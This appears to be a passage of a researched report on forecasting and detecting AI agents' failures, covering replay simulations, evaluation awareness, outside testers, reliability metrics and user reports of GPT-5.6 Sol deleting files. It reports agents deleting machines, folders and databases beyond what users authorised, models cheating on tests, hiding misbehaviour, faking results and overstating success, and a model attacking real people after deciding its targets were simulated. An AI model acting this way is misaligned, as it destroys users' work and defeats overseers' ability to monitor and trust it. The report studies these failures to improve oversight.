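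A companion study suggests that chat data is a poor basis for forecasting agents' failures. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For three recent models, the forecasts were within about a factor of three of the real rates on average. In a wider analysis of five models, errors for the six categories closest to agents' work, such as misreporting finished tasks, were about 37 times as large as errors for the rest. WildChat consists largely of short chats without tools, so replaying them gives a model few opportunities to fail as an agent would.

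A forecast is most useful if someone later checks it. OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but by the time GPT-5.6 was ready, the company had changed its simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates. OpenAI says it will prioritize such checks in future.

### Replaying the work of a coding agent

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its next step may be a command, and the result of that command depends on files, servers and accounts that have changed since. Running an untested model on the live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools by supplying the result of each command the agent issued.

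They gave this tool simulator the record of the original job, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier commands with their results, and read-only access to network services. The simulator could also run some commands on the copied code and return the real output. They tested the set-up on about 120,000 jobs that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. Another model was shown the real continuation of a job next to a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected if the two were impossible to tell apart.

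OpenAI reports a figure of 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the simulated work was fairly realistic, but a judge could still do better than guessing. The figure is also an average over many jobs. Most moments in a coding job are routine, and a simulator could handle those well but still be unconvincing at the unusual moment when an agent is about to delete something.

OpenAI used this kind of set-up to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 before release. The starting points came from its employees' work with GPT-5.5 and an early version of the new model. A monitoring model read both models' actions and chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) and rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Most misbehaviour, such as overstating success, scored low. Level 3 covers actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. OpenAI reserves level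 4 for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan, and the monitor had assigned it only in artificial tests.

These level-3 actions are the ones GPT-5.6 Sol took more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its employees' real work with the new model, it saw an increase of similar size, which lends the simulation some support. In one case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three named remote virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of those machines might be lost.

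OpenAI suspects that the increase comes partly from the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which the company's employees use widely. Instructions that stress persistence could strengthen the effect. OpenAI's simulation of ordinary ChatGPT use had forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. A developer that simulated only chats would have seen no sign of the problem with agents.

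A later simulation illustrates what a "low" absolute rate can mean. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had it and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue 54,218 internal Codex tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above (0.135%), or about one per 740 tasks, and Astra received 34 (0.063%). At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, someone who gave it 20 tasks a day would encounter a flagged action about every five weeks. By then, OpenAI had expanded the monitor's categories from 6 to 11, so this rate may differ from the one in the earlier simulation.

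The monitor can also flag tasks by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1 task in 2,000, about 27 of each model's flags would be false alarms, leaving 46 real cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7 for Astra. The newer model would still look better, and by a larger ratio, but both models' flag rates would overstate their real rates.

OpenAI cautioned that outside use differs from its own, and that caution applies to both simulations. Customers could reasonably expect GPT-5.6 Sol to overreach more often than GPT-5.5, but they couldn't tell how much more often on their own work. We also can't tell from the forecast whether the deletions users reported in July were part of the increase. OpenAI did advise people to supervise the model when it works as a coding agent, particularly on long jobs.

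### When a model recognises a test

Developers learn less from a test if the model behaves differently because it thinks someone is testing it. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. Researchers can look for it by asking a model whether a record comes from a test or from real use, or by reading a model's chain of thought for signs that it raised the question unprompted. A broader measure, which OpenAI calls metagaming, covers any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the work.

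Williams and colleagues applied all three measures to GPT-5.2. The tests included ones for scheming (deceiving people or working against them in secret) and reward hacking (cheating to get a good score), as well as SWE-Bench, a public test of programming skill.

| Setting | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
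| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

When asked, the model could identify nearly every purpose-built test, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It mentioned that it might be in a test much less often when it wasn't asked. Both rates were almost the same for replayed chats as for real ones, which is a strong argument for using replayed chats.

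Models have found some replays of agents' work easier to recognise. In the September simulation of Codex tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's trajectories and 9.6% of Astra's, compared with 0.76% in the original records. A mixture of models produced those records, so differences between models may explain some of the gap. To check whether awareness explained Astra's better behaviour, OpenAI excluded every task where either model had voiced a suspicion that it was being tested. Astra still received about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol.

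That check only removes suspicions that a model has put into words. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it wrote there. The result is reassuring about the suspicions the monitor could see, but the model may have recognised things it did not write down. Such checks may also become less reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

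A model may notice that it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else, so a high rate of test awareness doesn't by itself make the results wrong. The effect on the results depends on how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, and developers publish less about that.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this complaint about the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity in its automated audits, and 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness. A score that high means the awareness was linked to a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

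A model can behave worse when it suspects a test, because it may be careless with surroundings it believes are fake. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people.

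The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has concluded that the situation isn't real. The model may wrongly reach the same conclusion in real use. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects it is being tested, because that suspicion may be why it behaved well.

### Limited use inside the company

A replay starts from records of work that people gave to earlier models. A new model that can work for much longer will get into situations that those records don't contain. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes how this happened with an unreleased model designed to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

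OpenAI first allowed limited, monitored use of the model inside the company. The model then failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. Earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes acted outside the limits on its work. Some of its actions looked acceptable individually, and the problem became clear only from the whole sequence. A safeguard that approves or blocks each action separately can miss such problems.

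OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long jobs, so it trained the model to retain them. It also added a monitor that follows the entire trajectory and can pause the work and alert the user. It made long sessions easier for users to inspect. Developers mainly need tests on which better results lead to safer behaviour in real use, and OpenAI says this happened with its new tests.

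To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, though, partly because the reconstruction is imperfect and partly because the model's choices vary by chance. A single replay without misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence that the problem is gone.

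OpenAI then restored limited access. It cites the episode as support for releasing models in stages, a policy that is still disputed. The episode does show that a small, monitored group of users can expose failures the developer's tests missed, while the developer can still switch the model off. OpenAI gave no dates for the failures or the pause, so outsiders can't work out the detection lag, which is the time between a failure and someone responsible learning of it.

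By 20 July, several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It did not say how many tasks or hours of work those weeks included, so outsiders cannot use the rule of three to work out how high the failure rate might still be.

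## What outside testers find, and when

Outside testers run a new model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account. Some get access before the public does, including METR, the UK government's AISI, its American counterpart (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and Apollo Research, which looks for signs of deception. Most other testers, such as the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the research group Epoch AI and university groups, publish results on launch day or later.

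### Early access to an unreleased model

In 2025, METR received OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release and used the time to judge whether the model was capable enough to pose certain severe risks. METR did not assess alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals that its developers and users intend.

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published a report on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR the final version of the model and a second, "railfree" version. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, which ordinary users can't see, and OpenAI told METR about incidents from its internal use of the model.

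Even with this access, METR couldn't get a reliable measurement. It was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, either by exploiting bugs in the tests or by using methods that the tasks forbade. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores those runs:

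| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes the estimate too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs with cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about the model. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. A few more weeks of the same testing might not have helped, because the main difficulty was deciding how to score the runs.

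METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI, so its judgement was not fully independent of the developer.

METR again focused on capabilities, but it drew some reassurance from the misbehaviour that came to light. The model cheated and tried to hide misbehaviour, and OpenAI caught and reported such incidents. METR argues that a company able to do this would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. However, the cases OpenAI caught don't show how many it missed. METR adds that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. To rule this out, outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal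 systems, which ordinary pre-release tests don't provide.

### Why developers limit access

An unreleased model is a trade secret, and METR accepts the concern that every additional tester could leak details about it. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

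Competition also leaves little time for testing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), a comparison by the French technology site Le Recul. In late September, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after one week, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported. METR had four times as long with GPT-5.

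It is risky to test a model's successor more lightly on the grounds that the two are nearly the same. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 12 points higher than GPT-6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at the command line, and after a change that large in one kind of agent work, the failures may have changed too. A developer could still reasonably say that a month of testing makes no sense for a model that will be current for a week.

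Testing is also expensive. Artificial Analysis measured an average cost of $3.26 per task for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting. At that price, it would cost about $98,000 to run the 30,000 tasks needed for a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure. Running the 235,000 tasks needed to tell that rate from one twice as high would cost about $770,000 for this model alone. Week-long jobs would cost far more, and neither figure includes paying people to check the work. A large developer can afford this more easily than a university or a non-profit can.

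### From launch day to the second week

The public gets some independent results almost immediately. On 3 September, the day GPT-6 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the model 61 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score, compared with 66 for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a staggered release, with a limited set of organisations getting the model that day and other customers over the following days.

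The five-point gap disappeared the next day, when Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index. It added AA-Briefcase, a test built from multi-week office projects, and removed a science test on which models had become too good for the scores to be informative. Le Recul pointed out that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on the revised index. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index again on 27 October, so GPT-6 Astra's score had gone from 61 to 53 to 57 within eight weeks.

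Artificial Analysis had good reasons for these revisions. It wanted harder and more realistic tasks, and more tasks kept private so that developers can't train their models on them. It had also held back earlier updates to keep the index stable during major launches. But a launch-day score can be compared only with other scores from the same version of the index.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*). Three days later, Sobel (2026) published *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1*, a comparison on 26 coding tasks, for Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and testing models. The success rate rose from 53% for Fable 5.1 to 71% for Fable 5.2, mainly because the new model rarely failed partway through a run.

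OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, the date on the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026). That day, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked it just behind Fable 5.2. Nine days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a 206-task test by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

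| Model | Released in 2026 | Outside result | Days after release | What the testers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Artificial Analysis, 3 September | 2 | Coding tasks and a general index |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Artificial Analysis, 3 September | 0 | Coding tasks and a general index |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | Artificial Analysis, 29 September | 0 | Coding, office work and a general index |
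| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Sobel, 12 November | 3 | 26 coding tasks |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Artificial Analysis, 17 November | 0 | A general index that includes 70 science tasks for agents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Kan and colleagues, 26 November | 9 | 206 tasks in 11 fields |

The first outside result for each model therefore took at most three days. Outside testers can measure how well a model does its work very soon after a launch, but they can't detect rare failures that quickly. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks has a 2% chance of appearing in a test of 206 tasks. If an agent damaged nothing in those 206 tasks, the upper limit on its rate of damage would still be about 1.5%, by the rule of three.

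These tests are also designed mostly to measure good work rather than harm. For example, one part of the Intelligence Index tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept the agent's changes. An agent could write acceptable code and still delete something elsewhere on a user's machine.

Outside testers disagreed about whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2 was better. Kan and colleagues put Astra first, despite its poor results in software engineering. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index at its highest effort setting but tied with Astra at 62 points one setting lower. These results are compatible because the testers used different tasks, settings and grading methods. A buyer should give most weight to the test that best resembles the work the model will do.

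In the SemiAnalysis test's section on alignment, GPT-6.2 Astra also scored higher than Fable 5.2, 37.6% to 9.3%, largely because Astra asked for permission before acting in healthcare and insurance tasks and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, still judged Astra to be "pretty misaligned" and prone to going beyond what users asked for. The score and his judgment could both be right. The test has 206 tasks across 11 fields, an average of about 19 per field, so a model could do well in this section and still overreach in the kinds of work it doesn't cover.

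### Work that people grade by hand

Most quick tests rely on automatic grading, but Epoch AI had people grade models' output by the standard it expects of its own employees. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A model can therefore lead the benchmarks and still produce work an employer would not accept.

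Epoch had published a similar round in October, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and planning research. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

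GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 led that round with 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this means the models' work met 65% of the criteria for a human employee, not that they finished 65% of the tasks. Epoch would have rejected every piece of that work or sent it back for revision. The leading models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse on open-ended ones that called for judgement. For example, Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's style to follow when it designed a graphic, but it included too much information for the chart to be readable. An Epoch designer given the same task made a simple, clear one.

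In one of the October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic grader that only checked for a complete report with plausible statistics might have passed this work. A person who knows how such experiments go wrong can trace the finding to the output limit.

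Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one in a single try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing solved tasks keeps a test informative but lowers the average score, so the average could stay the same from one round to the next even if models have improved.

Agents also produce few fully acceptable results on other tests with strict standards. In the Remote Labor Index, agents attempt real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent passes on a project if people judge its result to be at least as good as a paid professional's work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. When the test first came out, the best agent passed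 on 2.5%.

The agents had up to 24 hours of computing time per project, and a second agent criticised each draft before the first revised it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In one project, GPT-5.5 faked a rendering, a finished image of a 3D design. A judge had to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry to catch this. If the judges had looked only at the image, they could have counted the fake as a success.

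A model can also get the highest score on a test while fully completing almost none of the tasks. When Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Briefcase, Fable 5 had the highest average but met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks, or about three of them. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that no model met even half the criteria on 31 tasks. For someone who plans to use an agent's work without checking it, the 3% matters more than the average.

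### Why one run per task can mislead

An agent that attempts the same task twice may succeed once and fail once. Suppose two identical agents each have a 60% chance of completing any task, and each tries 11 tasks, once per task. About half the time, one of them will complete at least two more tasks than the other, a gap of 18 percentage points or more. Anyone who saw only the scores might conclude that the higher-scoring agent was better.

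Epoch's October round also had 11 tasks with one attempt each, but its graders gave partial credit, which usually makes scores less noisy. Even so, repeated attempts might reveal a real difference between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which tied at 65%.

The same success rate on single attempts can also mean different things to different users. An agent with an independent 60% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in five attempts 99% of the time, but will succeed in all five only 8% of the time. The 99% figure applies to a programmer who can ask for five versions and recognise a good one, and the 8% figure to a business that lets the agent process five refunds without review.

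Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, all at Princeton University, tried to measure such differences in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests included 165 tasks from GAIA, which covers general assistance such as web browsing and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions, or 955 runs per model.

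Their measure of outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs end the same way, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent that always completes 60% of the tasks and always fails the rest therefore scores 1. An agent that succeeds in three of five runs on every task scores 0.04, although both have a success rate of 60%.

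The first agent is much easier to work with, because its users can learn which tasks to give it. But an agent that failed every run of every task would also score 1, so the measure is only useful alongside the success rate. Five runs give only a rough estimate for any single task. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because so few runs often split unevenly by chance.

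Rabanser and colleagues used 12 measures in all, which they grouped into four dimensions:

| Dimension | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, used the same kinds of action, took them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much of its success rate the agent kept when tools failed, data formats changed, or the instructions used different words |
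| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matched its success rate, whether it was more confident when it succeeded, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent broke rules, and how serious the violations were |

The robustness tests made tools fail with a probability of 20% and used five rewordings of each task. An agent whose success rate fell from 60% to 54% under these conditions would score 0.9. Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many had more trouble with reworded instructions for the same task.

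Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but take them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. The models' stated confidence had become more accurate overall, but on GAIA it had not become noticeably better at separating successes from failures, and for some of the newest models it was worse. A user therefore can't safely check only the work in which an agent reports low confidence.

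Across 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while success rates rose considerably. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Each test used a single harness, and a different one could change these results. The study's newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are also older than the ones testers examined in November. The study therefore can't establish whether Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra is more consistent.

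Errors in a test can make an agent look less reliable than it is. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. When an answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and says it is confident is marked as failing and looks overconfident. With the faulty tasks removed, success rates rose and the agents' confidence matched their results better.

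Recent models broke fewer of the customer-service rules than older ones did, and serious violations were rare. The most common problem was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The researchers kept safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. Under their formula, an agent that does the most serious kind of harm in 1 of every 100 tasks, and no other harm, scores 0.99 for safety.

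## User reports in the first weeks after release

Once a model is on general release, people run it on computers that hold their real files, with settings and habits that no tester planned for. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the general public on 9 July 2026. The first widely read report of lost files came one day later, OpenAI's explanation came seven days after release, and news of a fix came 42 days after release.

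### The file deletions, day by day

About two weeks before release, OpenAI had published a warning in the system card for a limited preview of the model. It had found that in coding work the model could be too eager to finish, tended to treat anything the user hadn't clearly forbidden as allowed, and could be careless with destructive actions. Сизов (2026) quotes the warning in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article.

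On 10 July (day 1), Matt Shumer, the founder of the AI start-up OthersideAI, wrote that the model had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, he was using Ultra, a highly autonomous setting of Codex. During a clean-up, a second agent reviewing the work ran a delete command on his whole home folder, and Shumer stopped it too late to save most of the files. eWeek explained that the command in his screenshot erases files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash.

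On 13 July (day 4), the developer Bruno Lemos reported that the model had wiped his live database. According to a Chinese account of the deletions, *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026), Lemos had only wanted a small set of test data to try out his app on his own computer. The agent produced the data and ran some tests, then began clearing data without being asked. It later told Lemos that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Such tests often empty a database's tables to start from a known state, which is harmless on a practice copy. Lemos had made a backup by hand an hour earlier.

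By 15 July, eWeek had reported a third case. Joey Kudish, another developer, said the agent had finished his task correctly and then started a clean-up he hadn't asked for. It gave a wrong or incomplete folder location to a helper agent, which began deleting files from his home folder. He also had backups.

OpenAI responded publicly on 16 July (day 7). Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, gave a cause and promised more safeguards, with a detailed post-mortem to follow "in the coming days". He said such incidents happen "extremely rarely", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. OpenAI accepted that the deletions shouldn't happen even when a user has turned the protections off, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

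News of a fix came five weeks later. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) is dated 20 August.

### The cause OpenAI gave

On Mac and Linux computers, HOME is a setting that programs use to find the user's personal folder, which usually holds documents, downloads and projects. An agent that needs scratch space can point HOME at an empty temporary folder, let programs write their files there, and delete the folder at the end. In the statement that Willison reposted, Sottiaux said that GPT-5.6 had tried to do this and deleted the real home folder by mistake. This could happen, for example, if the delete command ran in a new session, where HOME still had its original value.

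Codex has two protections that could catch such a mistake. The sandbox normally confines the agent to the project folder, and auto-review checks high-risk actions and rejects dangerous ones. Sottiaux said the deletions most commonly happened when users had neither protection on.

The August fix addressed several of these steps. OpenAI told Codex not to reuse settings such as HOME for temporary clean-ups, strengthened the automatic checks on risky deletions, and added training against destructive behaviour, according to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*. Renascence, relying on The Decoder, adds that Codex now checks a delete command's target before running it. OpenAI also closed off one way that full-access mode could turn on unintentionally. Both accounts are brief and second-hand, so they may leave out details.

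If full-access mode could come on by accident, some people may have been exposed without knowing it, and a victim who reported being in the normal mode could have been mistaken.

By Lemos's account, tests emptied the tables of a live database and no temporary folder was involved, so the HOME mistake doesn't explain what happened to him. Checking the targets of delete commands might not prevent a repeat, because a command that runs tests doesn't look like a deletion. Keeping the live database's password from the agent would be more reliable.

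Some of the coverage also overstated how definite OpenAI's explanation was. Sottiaux had said "most commonly", which Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changed to "almost always". By 20 July, Vaughan (2026) was writing in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that every reported deletion had happened in full-access mode without a sandbox. That may be true of the reports Vaughan had seen. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that Lemos was also using full-access mode, but eWeek gives the setting only for Shumer. The wording matters to someone deciding whether the default mode is safe, because "most commonly" does not rule out deletions with the protections on.

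### What the public knew, and when

| Day | Does it happen? | What goes wrong? | In which settings? | How often? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (10 July) | One user's account, with a screenshot | A delete command hit the home folder | Full access, in one case | Unknown |
| 4 (13 July) | A second account, of a different kind of loss | Tests emptied a live database | Full access, apparently in both cases | Unknown |
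| 7 (16 July) | OpenAI confirms that files were deleted | The HOME mistake | Mostly full access without sandbox or auto-review | "Extremely rarely", no figure |
| 42 (20 August) | No longer in doubt | OpenAI has a fix for the HOME mistake | Full access, which could come on by accident | No figure |

Evidence that the failure was real rose from the lowest of Yan's four levels on day 1, the reporter's account alone, to the highest six days later, confirmation by a maintainer. Shumer's post was a good reason to switch off full-access mode on day 1, well before anyone could say how common the problem was, because users lose little by switching it off and a lost home folder may be irreplaceable.

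Evidence about how often deletions happened hardly improved. "A handful of reports" covers only the cases OpenAI investigated, so it leaves out everyone who lost files and didn't report it. "Extremely rarely" is hard to interpret without a denominator, and even an accurate rate across all Codex tasks would understate the risk in full-access mode, where most of the deletions happened.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a rate for the deletions, or the number of tasks needed to calculate one. The closest figure is the rate of flagged actions in its September replays of internal coding tasks, which covers much more than deletions. On 16 September, the company also introduced a scheme for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It published six reports on behaviour from the previous six months, but these were selected cases,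 so they can't be used to calculate a rate. On day 6, 李 (2026) wrote in the Chinese news report *大模型安全拉响警报* that it was hard to say how common such incidents were in practice, and this was still largely true for outsiders after the fix.

### Was GPT-5.6 Sol worse than earlier models?

The best reason to think so is that OpenAI had found in pre-release tests that the model was more prone than GPT-5.5 to overreach and to overwrite planted data. The July cases of Kudish and Lemos fit that finding closely, since neither had asked for a clean-up. Shumer's loss occurred during a clean-up, so the clearest error there was the choice of target.

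The posts themselves are much weaker evidence of a change, because users had reported similar losses with earlier models. In February 2026, a Reddit user trying to remove some temporary folders lost the contents of a whole drive. *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* (Herter, 2026) traces the loss to a script with the wrong punctuation around a folder name. Windows interpreted a leftover backslash as the top level of the drive.

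In March, users of the next version, GPT-5.4, reported losing files in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. One user, who ran it with full access on 7 March, found files missing from a project, the desktop and several other folders. Another reported asking the agent to remove unnecessary files from one project and losing 700 GB, including years of personal files. That user first noticed when error messages appeared about files the agent had no permission to delete.

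Losing a live database wasn't new either. On 25 April, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor deleted the database of a company called PocketOS and the backups stored beside it. *The Nine-Second Database Deletion* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that this took one command and nine seconds. The company's hosting provider restored the data from internal backups that it didn't advertise as part of its normal service.

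Lemos wrote that no other model had ever done this to him. Many users could truthfully write the same thing about a new model that was no worse than the older ones. Suppose 100,000 users have each given older models 5,000 tasks, and each gives a new model 80 tasks in its first four days. If every model, old or new, ruins 1 task in 10,000, about 800 users will lose work to the new model, and about 480 of them will never have lost work to a model before.

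Comparing the number of posts about each model doesn't show which one fails more often. If people give a new model twice as many tasks as the old one, use full-access mode for twice the share of them, and are twice as likely to post about a loss, there will be eight times as many posts even if the failure rate is the same.

A real increase could also be invisible, because a handful of public reports about each model is too few for a comparison.

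GPT-5.6 Sol was probably somewhat more likely than GPT-5.5 to take destructive actions that nobody had asked for. That judgement rests on OpenAI's comparisons of the two models and would be just as strong without Shumer's post. The user reports showed that people could lose files to this behaviour outside a test, and they revealed the specific HOME mistake.

### How attention produces more reports

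Shumer was already well known among people who follow AI, and the post had 4.5 million views by the time the blog paddo.dev covered the case in an article that AI Incident Database collected. The users on OpenAI's forum in March had lost comparable amounts of data, but they were posting in a support thread. If Shumer had been one of them, the problem might have drawn wide attention starting with GPT-5.4.

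Publicity then made people more likely to report. Someone who loses files after reading such a story knows what to blame and where to post, and expects others to be interested. Lemos posted three days after Shumer, and a Reddit thread began collecting more examples. Some of these people would have posted anyway, but the dates alone aren't enough to tell which.

The number of articles also grew much faster than the number of known victims. Articles in English, Chinese and Ukrainian relied mainly on Shumer, Lemos and, in some cases, Kudish. On 16 July, OpenAI spoke of a handful of reports. Three days later, Ammon News' *OpenAI gives warning about potentially disastrous ChatGPT behaviour* (2026) referred to "numerous users" but named only Lemos and Shumer. The number of separate victims is therefore a better guide to how many people lost files than the number of articles.

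Publicity can also reduce the number of failures. Shumer warned people not to give the model full access on any computer that mattered. 鹭羽 reported that commenters advised others to make backups, use the sandbox and keep agents away from live systems. Users who followed this advice were less exposed to the failure. Deletions may therefore have become less common before OpenAI fixed anything, so a drop in reports after 20 August wouldn't prove that the fix worked. OpenAI could test the fix by comparing deletions per full-access task before and after it.

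### Two later deletions

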